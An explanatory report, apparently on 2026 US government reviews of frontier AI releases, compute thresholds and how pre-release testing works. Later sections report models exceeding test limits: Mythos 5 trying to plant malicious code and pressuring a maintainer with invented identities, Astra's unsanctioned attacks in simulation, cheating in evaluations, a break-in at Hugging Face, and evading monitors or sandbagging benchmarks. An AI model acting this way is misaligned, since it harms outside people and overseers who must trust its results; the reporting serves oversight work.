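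Anthropic replied that the reported problem was narrow, that no one had shown it leading to harm, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same findings. It had received only verbal evidence from the government. It warned that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to how officials had done so and asked for a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

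Several outside security experts sided with the company. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report", and that the model had given the kind of help defenders need. Her opinion carries more weight than most because she had read Amazon's report, although Anthropic had shown it to her. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Fortune that criminals do not care about export rules and that the government should concentrate on hardening systems. His is a weaker objection to this order, because withholding a model can still deny criminals capabilities they cannot get elsewhere, and officials believed no other model was as capable as Fable 5.

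Journalists also reported that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Many AI security experts responded that every current model can be jailbroken in some way and that they know of no technical fix. If officials did insist on this, no developer could have complied.

Critics also asked why the government had singled out Anthropic, which was still fighting its "supply chain risk" designation in court. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, publicly celebrated the order. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached Mythos's level and that future models at that level would also have to go through the administration. OpenAI's experience two weeks later suggests this was at least partly true.

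### Two stages of relief

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, but on Thursday Politico reported that a deal was being worked out.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which removed the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the first report of the letter, put the number of approved organisations at more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these organisations. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

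The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so the government had cleared the version with fewer safeguards before the one with more. This makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the underlying model, since they could vet 100 institutions but not the general public.

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after switching it off. The main change was a new classifier, which Anthropic trained while working closely with the government. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the method in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. It also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before.

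During the suspension, Anthropic tested whether older and weaker models could do the things described in Amazon's findings, and reported that many could. It also said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate on 12 June.

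At the same time, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to major new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside the government's testers, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the department's decision to drop the controls to the company's security commitments. These may have been less of a concession than they appear, since Anthropic said some of them reflected work it was already doing.

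The company also proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score each jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still take, and how easily other people could find the method. It might have narrowed the argument in June, when Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic would presumably have scored the finding low on the first criterion and the government high, but they could then have tested that specific claim.

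### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was meanwhile preparing to release GPT-5.6, three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. It had been showing them to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had held meetings at the White House in early June. Officials therefore intervened before the models' release, which they had not done with Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

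The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House's science office, according to Axios' source. Altman also discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. In a memo reported by The Information on 25 June, Altman told employees that OpenAI would start with a limited release and hoped to release the model generally a "couple of weeks later".

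The source said the reason was "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) rated the model below "Critical", the label for the most dangerous capabilities in the company's own Preparedness Framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a working attack on its own. But OpenAI said benchmarks could not capture every possible use, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

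The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI said that it had "shared" their participation with the government, which suggests that it notified officials rather than sought their approval. But Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the companies, and that OpenAI had not expected officials to approve each customer. The letters about trusted partners that the government withheld from Protect Democracy date from 25 June onward. They may support Axios' version, although some could concern Mythos 5.

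OpenAI complied with the request but criticised it publicly. It said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", since it kept the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the preview as the quickest way to a general release while the government worked out a repeatable process. Tom's Hardware, however, cited a source who said the government had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval.

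CAISI ran further tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported on 8 July that a source had confirmed a "green light" for general release the day before. A White House official rejected that description, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and companies alone decide when to release their models.

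The official was right that the June order required no permission, but the people involved had acted as though it did. OpenAI said it had received a green light, according to Fortune (2026). A week earlier, Lutnick had similarly written that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

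OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after a 13-day preview. Altman had told his staff to expect roughly that timing, so the final round of testing does not seem to have added much delay. The testing may have improved the product. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" and called the government's technical abilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)), though he had good reason to be polite about officials who would see his next model.

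### Astra and the releases that followed

That next model was GPT-6 Astra, and this time OpenAI itself slowed the release. On 7 August, four days after the White House said its framework was complete, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The company paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and said it would have government agencies test the model. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

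By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working attack that ran commands on the host computer. The company had also strengthened the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

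Part of the delay was due to an earlier incident rather than Astra's own test results. OpenAI models undergoing a cyber test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks while it secured the infrastructure, and held back a larger training run for future versions until 28 August.

Altman confirmed on 2 September that the administration had reviewed Astra. He called the review a "productive process" and said that taking part was voluntary, "but we of course did it" (Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations the next day, and paying customers were due to get access within days. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had requested no changes, according to Constantin's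 *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026).

The government reportedly asked for no changes to a model that OpenAI rated Critical, eight weeks after the company had made many changes to a model it rated lower. OpenAI may have already done what officials would have asked for, by delaying the release, improving the safeguards and restricting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group. The review may also have been less demanding. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without the government's findings, and OpenAI's two statements do not say when officials had the model.

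OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline in monitorability serious (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). The June order calls for measuring only cyber capabilities, so officials could review a model and find nothing to change without having considered this problem.

Government reviews continued after Astra. The withheld letters about trusted partners continue until 17 September, and the White House asked that same month for new models to be kept from British testers. OpenAI itself pulled the release of GPT-6.1 in late September over security worries, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. The report gives no sign that the government asked it to.

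### The cryptography request of December 2026

In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's summary, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency wanted a small team that coordinated with it to do any further work. Earlier interventions had concerned who could use a finished model, but this request would limit what the companies did with models inside their own laboratories.

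In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, the two companies explained that while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to adopt those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

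Their statement said the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause. These steps may partly address what the agency reportedly wanted, but restricting access to existing findings does not stop the search for more.

The government has stronger grounds for secrecy here than it had in June, because a published method could help attackers long before everyone replaces the vulnerable systems. Britain's cybersecurity agency also confirmed, after a US briefing, that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). No comparable outside body had confirmed the government's view of Fable 5. The case for stopping research is weaker. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing,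 we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the work, because such discoveries may not stay within one country or a few laboratories.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Who asked | Form | Reason given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Officials by phone, then the Commerce Secretary | A request, then a binding letter | None in the letter; officials later cited weak safeguards and the need to harden government systems | Mythos 5 cleared for selected institutions after 14 days; Fable 5 back for everyone after 19 |
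| GPT-5.6 | Two White House offices | A request | "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source | General release after a 13-day preview |
| GPT-6 Astra | No reported request for a delay | A voluntary review | OpenAI gave its own reasons for delaying | Staged release from 3 September, reportedly with no changes requested |
| Cryptography research | The National Security Agency, according to the New York Times | A request | Newly found weaknesses in widely used cryptography form the background | Restricted access to the findings; no pause announced |

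Only the order to Anthropic was legally binding, but it probably made the later requests harder to refuse. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after Anthropic lost its two newest products in a day. A person familiar with the Anthropic case predicted this effect, telling Axios that the result was a "de-facto licensing regime" and that companies "will not screw with the White House".

No single office was in charge. The Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, two White House offices approached OpenAI, Bessent took part in the talks with both companies, and the National Security Agency reportedly made the December request. A developer preparing a release in June could not have known whose agreement it needed. Lutnick wanted to hear from every relevant part of the government, which suggests that officials were not certain either.

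Both June disputes ended through negotiation. The companies sent engineers to Washington, changed their products and released their models, but the government published neither its test results nor the standard the models had to meet. The closest thing to a public finding is CAISI's praise for Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic reported.

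## Choosing which models to review

In June 2026 US officials selected Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 case by case. A standing review needs a trigger, a rule that sets in advance which models the review covers. Existing rules use the computing power used in training, the model's measured capabilities, or the size of the developer.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
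| Computing power used in training | Models from very large training runs, before anyone has tested them | Models that gain their abilities more cheaply | The developer, and a regulator that can see its records |
| Measured capability | Dangerous skills in a model of any size | Skills the test leaves out or the testers fail to bring out | Anyone who has both the test and the model |
| Developer's revenue | Established companies that can afford to comply | Small or new developers with a dangerous model | Auditors and tax authorities |

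### Estimating the computing power

Rules of the first kind count floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications that a computer performs during training. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers how to estimate the total. For many large language models, they can use a simple approximation:

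operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the sum of about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

The approximation works for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many newer models send each token through only part of the network, so using their full parameter count would overstate the total.

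The European Commission also accepts an estimate based on hardware, calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. In one of its examples, Nvidia's H100 chip runs at half its peak of 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, training the model above would take 30,000 chips about three months. Few organisations can run a job of that size, and it leaves bills and usage logs that a regulator could compare with the developer's figure.

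| Rule | Threshold (operations) | The example model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | 12 times the threshold | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | 1.2 times the threshold | In force |
| President Biden's Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ | 1.2 times the threshold | Rescinded in January 2025 |

None of these rules automatically sends a model to a government tester. Biden's order required reports, and SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. In the EU, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the notice must include the estimate and the method behind it.

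The developer makes the estimate, and the Commission's guidelines allow an error of 30% either way. For the example model, the true figure could be from 0.84 × 10²⁶ to 1.56 × 10²⁶. The EU's rules would cover the model anywhere in that range, but under California's law, a developer with the same uncertainty could not be sure that it had crossed the threshold.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand information from developers and access to their models, so it can check an estimate it doubts. Its evaluation unit is too small to check many at once. Stan (2026) reported the unit's size in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, just before those powers took effect.

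### Why a fixed threshold goes out of date

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ dates from 2023 and was still in the law as consolidated on 27 July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*). In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months. The Commission can change the number without new legislation but had not committed to doing so. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

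There is also an argument for lowering the threshold, because developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At those rates, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in seven months to about two years.

The two arguments conflict because people want the threshold to serve different purposes, and no single number can serve both for long. A government that wants to review only the few most advanced models has to raise the threshold as training runs grow, while one that wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability has to lower it as training gets cheaper.

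### How capable models stay below the line

Distillation, which trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, illustrates the problem. The EU guidelines exclude the computing power used to train the larger "parent" model but include the computing power used to generate private training data with it, even data the developer later discards.

Suppose the example model writes 5 trillion tokens of training text for a new model with 50 billion parameters. Training the new model takes 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Writing the text takes roughly another 5 × 10²⁴, at two operations per parameter per token. The total is 6.5 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold even though the example model was 12 times above it. If the developer had discarded half of the text, the example model would have had to write twice as much. The total would then have been 1.15 × 10²⁵ and the EU would presume systemic risk,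 although the new model might be equally dangerous in both cases.

Further training can also add a skill with little extra compute. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning, which is additional training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. The EU and California both count this compute towards a model's total, but an extra 1% rarely pushes a model over a threshold.

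Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the EU guidelines, a company that fine-tunes another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. For the example model, that threshold would be 4 × 10²⁵ operations, over 30 times as many as a typical fine-tune uses.

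Extra computation at the time of use is even harder to capture, because it needs no more training. A model can produce many answers and pick the best, or reason for longer before it replies. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that uses these methods. Those figures are illustrative, but Mythos Preview also did better with more tokens in UK AISI's test.

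None of the three rules in the table counts this computation. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including it in any measure of a model's performance. This would be difficult in a review before release, because the developer doesn't yet know how much computing power customers will use on a task.

Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for a first screening but can't be the whole system. That seems right. A training threshold gives officials enough notice to arrange a test, and most models that matter still come from large training runs. To cover the rest, the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. The Commission says a model's autonomy and ability to use tools can decide the matter.

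### What revenue adds

SB 53 defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that meet both criteria, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

An earlier version of the bill set the figure at $100 million, and legislators raised it to meet objections, according to a California State Assembly (2025) committee analysis. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. A state department now reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes, the National Law Review reports.

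Revenue is the easiest of the three triggers to verify, and SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company can't avoid the trigger by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. But revenue mainly shows whether a company can afford to comply and is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model before it sells anything. Because the law uses the previous year's revenue, a company that earned $300 million in 2025 and $5 billion in 2026 would not count as a large developer until January 2027. If a review is meant to find dangerous models, low revenue is a better reason to reduce a developer's paperwork than to exempt its models from testing.

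### Measured capability and the secret benchmark

The US order of June 2026 covers models based on capability alone. It could cover a small distilled model with strong hacking skills but would not cover a huge model without them. This criterion is hard to apply in practice because someone has to test a model to find out whether the order covers it. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part or officials draw the criteria too narrowly.

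The benchmark used to choose which models to review is classified, and there are two main reasons to keep it secret. A developer that knew the tasks could escape review by training a model to fail them while keeping most of its hacking ability. The tasks may also reveal gaps in what the government knows. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect, but she opposes the arrangement as a whole.

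The first reason is weakened by the White House's statement that companies may use the benchmark to assess their own models. If companies can run the benchmark, they may also be able to train against it, and secrecy would then mainly keep out independent researchers. The second reason holds whether or not developers see the benchmark.

The main problem with secrecy for developers is unpredictability. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and noted that the criteria will not go through the public comment that federal standards usually receive. A company could therefore plan a launch and learn late that its model is covered.

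Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman, chief executive of the Abundance Institute, on another problem: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The label could matter even to a company that declines the program, because officials who consider a model dangerous have other powers, as Anthropic discovered. EU developers have more protection here because the Commission's guidelines set out a procedure for contesting a classification.

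Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Hickok points out that outside researchers can't learn where the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. Even some of a developer's own staff may lack the clearance to see the results. A benchmark can contain, for example, a broken task that every model fails or a scoring program that rejects correct answers. Outside researchers often catch such faults in public benchmarks, but only a small group of officials and cleared staff could catch them in a secret one.

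The case for secrecy is strongest for the tasks themselves. Officials could publish the kinds of skill they test, the scoring method and the rate of known errors without revealing any tasks. They could also release old tasks after replacing them. Publishing the threshold carries slightly more risk, because a developer could aim just below it, but developers can already do that with a computing threshold.

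### Outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to concentrating power in one office. It interprets the order as letting the director of the National Security Agency both set the standard and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside that office would then be responsible for checking either step for mistakes.

The federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as third-party assessors. These centres are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts. The federation's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already work on AI and cybersecurity and don't depend on money from the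 developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services.

The federation concedes that another assessor would take more time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Time may be the tighter constraint, since the order gives the government at most 30 days with a model, and any days spent handing over results would leave fewer for testing.

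The proposal would help more with technical errors than with institutional bias, because the centres would be independent of AI companies but not of the Defense Department, which pays them and contains the National Security Agency. An assessor that relies on the department for contracts may hesitate to say that the threshold is wrong. Publishing an unclassified summary of each assessor's disagreements with the agency would reduce that risk.

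### Open-weight and foreign models

A well-chosen threshold is of little use if the review excludes the model or the developer never submits it. The US framework reportedly excludes open-weight models, and foreign developers have reasons not to submit theirs. Ropes & Gray points out that giving an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency may raise national security concerns in the developer's own country. A Chinese company would be especially unlikely to submit one, and a French company might hesitate.

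EU law reaches further, covering developers established outside the EU (text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, 2026), and Article 51 makes no exception for open-weight models. The Commission can restrict a model on the EU market or withdraw it. This gives it leverage over a company with European customers, but not over one that posts a model online and seeks no business in Europe.

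Outsiders can apply computing thresholds more easily to open-weight models than to closed ones. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters and, given the number of training tokens, roughly estimate how much computation was used to train it. A government can also run its own capability tests without the developer's consent. But unless the developer cooperates earlier, the government can start testing only after release, when attackers have the model too. Defenders can still use the results to decide what to fix, but they get no head start on attackers.

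## Getting access to a model and testing it

A government needs the developer's help to test a closed model before its release. The two sides agree on terms, which version the testers will use, and how much of it they can see. The testers then evaluate the model and report back.

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them. UK AISI lists two joint pre-release tests that resulted from the agreement, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19 November 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (18 December 2024). These tests are now mainly of historical interest, because the best models in 2024 could barely complete cyber tasks meant for beginners, and UK AISI has had to replace its tests several times since.

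### Agreeing the terms

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, disclosed some of the terms of its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its summary (METR, 2026). OpenAI let METR publish the unflattering finding that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. But a company with a right of approval can also remove findings, and readers have little way of checking whether it did.

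Government testers have more to negotiate because they may bring secret information of their own. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state testers can use national security information that others lack. NIST says that government evaluators in the United States regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes.

Security terms have to prevent both theft of the model and harm by the model to people outside the test. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. UK AISI's *Incident Report* traces the problem to a comparison of two simulated networks, on which the institute had run seven models a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, models took 19 actions in total that went outside the limits of the test and were aimed at real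 people and organisations.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

The overall rate was 8%, but it varied widely between models. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, or 3%. Both rates are rough. In some runs, a faulty prompt made going out of scope seem like the only way to solve the task. One agent also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent.

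UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. It had judged this acceptable for earlier models and admitted that it was too slow to revisit the decision. Only seven months earlier, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) had said that no model in the institute's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. The institute now requires testers to justify internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action during a run.

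UK AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra for the same behaviour without real targets. Other AI models simulated the whole environment, including the results of each action. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Simulation is much safer than using real targets, but a model may detect that its environment is simulated.

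### Fixing the version

Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training, and two checkpoints of the same model can differ considerably.

For example, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network attack, in six of ten attempts, up from three for the first checkpoint. The later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, an industrial simulation that the first had failed to complete, in three of ten attempts.

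The improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. If two versions both had a true success rate of 45%, their results over ten attempts each would differ by at least three successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely, because no model had completed that simulation before.

Developers can sometimes give testers the final checkpoint, as happened when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. When they can't, the testing agreement could identify the checkpoint tested and require the developer to disclose any later training. Testers could then repeat a short set of tests before release.

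Changing a model's safeguards after testing affects only some of the findings. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with tighter cyber safeguards than the version UK AISI had tested. The institute had switched the safeguards off to measure capability, so its result still stands, but a test of how well the old safeguards held would have gone out of date.

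### Choosing the depth of access

Testers usually reach a closed model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's servers. The developer keeps the model's parameters, or weights, and decides what else testers can see.

| Access | What testers can conclude | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What a customer can get from the model | Whether a failure reflects a lack of skill or a refusal |
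| Reduced safeguards | Roughly what the model could do for someone who defeated its protections | How hard those protections are to defeat |
| Raw reasoning | Whether the model wrote about cheating or suspected a test | What the model did without writing about it |
| Internal records | How the developer trained, tested and used the model | Whether the records are complete and accurate |
| Weights | Whether further training would remove safeguards or add skills | What an attacker with more time or better data could do |

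Testers often need several kinds of access together. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. If the normal version refuses a task that the railfree version completes, testers know that only the safeguards keep users from getting that capability.

Partial access limits what evaluators can learn. UK AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it had to leave both out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating.

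METR's list of what it received does not include weights, which developers guard closely because anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's controls. Access to weights allows more kinds of experiments, as tests of open-weight models show. In October 2026, UK AISI examined whether removing dangerous data from the training of protein models made them safer. The method worked, but fine-tuning might undo the protection. Testers can check for that only by training the model further, which ordinary queries don't allow.

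### Running the tests

Testers can start with short automated tasks because these are easy to repeat. UK AISI has a set of self-contained cyber tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert would need. The institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It gives each model up to 2.5 million tokens per task and calculates the length of task that the model can complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that was 16 minutes.

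By May 2026 this collection had become too easy for the best models. Only six tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the token limit. The collection therefore could not measure the upper limit of the model's ability.

UK AISI spent five months building a longer simulation called Zero Energy, which represents the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the security firm SpecterOps helped build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Earlier simulations contained a planted weakness for the model to find. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had stronger security controls and no planted weakness.

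| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Headlines about a five-hour break-in refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The typical run took almost three times as long. The speed and reliability are still remarkable, because the institute had expected this network to stay difficult for some time.

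Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour that UK AISI had not seen before in its simulations. The institute said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both. One criterion for that rating is the ability to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

The test shows less about breaking in from outside, because a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. They were in the position of an attacker who already has a foothold but no login details. No security team was watching, and the network was smaller than most corporate ones. In the next version, the institute plans to test attacks that start outside the network separately from those that start inside it.

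#### Expert probing and human trials

People still have to interpret automated scores. UK AISI's staff read the records of test runs before publishing capability results, to check that successes were genuine. Experts also attack safeguards directly, and some of their methods can then be automated. In February 2026 the institute's red team introduced an automated way to produce universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. The team has also tried to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally, which testers could not do with an ordinary customer account.

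Unlike the methods above, a human trial can measure how much a model helps a person. One group gets the model, another gets only ordinary tools, and researchers compare how well they do. UK AISI has used large experiments with people to study how AI models persuade, and published the results in the journal *Science* in December 2025. Recruiting participants and giving them time to complete realistic work can take much longer than running software, so human trials are better suited to questions about a whole generation of models than to a review of one release.

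#### Reporting back

Testers' findings are most useful to a developer while it can still change the product. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI published the model's system card, a document on its abilities and safety, on 17 November. The four days in between would be enough to adjust filters or account checks but probably not to retrain the model and test it again.

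Developers may also publish the testers' findings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on UK AISI's tests of the model's behaviour and of how easily people can monitor its reasoning. CAISI does not appear to have published a 2026 evaluation of an American model, so outsiders depend on developers for its findings, as they did with Fable 5.

### How a test can mislead

Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Testers have reason to suspect this when scores keep rising as they allow more tokens or provide better tools. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising its limits on computing power changed the measured capability of AI agents and how fast the field seemed to be advancing. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so the model's failure is weaker evidence than the two Astra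 models' success.

Too little time has a similar effect, because testers try fewer approaches and leave some dangers untested. A report can show these gaps by listing unfinished runs and skipped subjects. Without that list, a reader may take the absence of a finding as a sign that the model is safe.

A model's score can overstate its ability if it saw the test questions in training, because it may remember answers it could not have worked out. The usual sign is a much better score on old, public questions than on new ones of similar difficulty. This can't easily explain the Zero Energy results. The network had never been used before the models were tested on it, and the institute had turned off their internet access. Future models may have an advantage, because the institute has now published a technical report on the network.

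Cheating can also inflate a score. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes attempted actions that broke the rules or fell outside the task. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. In one test, which a mistake had made impossible to complete, a model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's systems.

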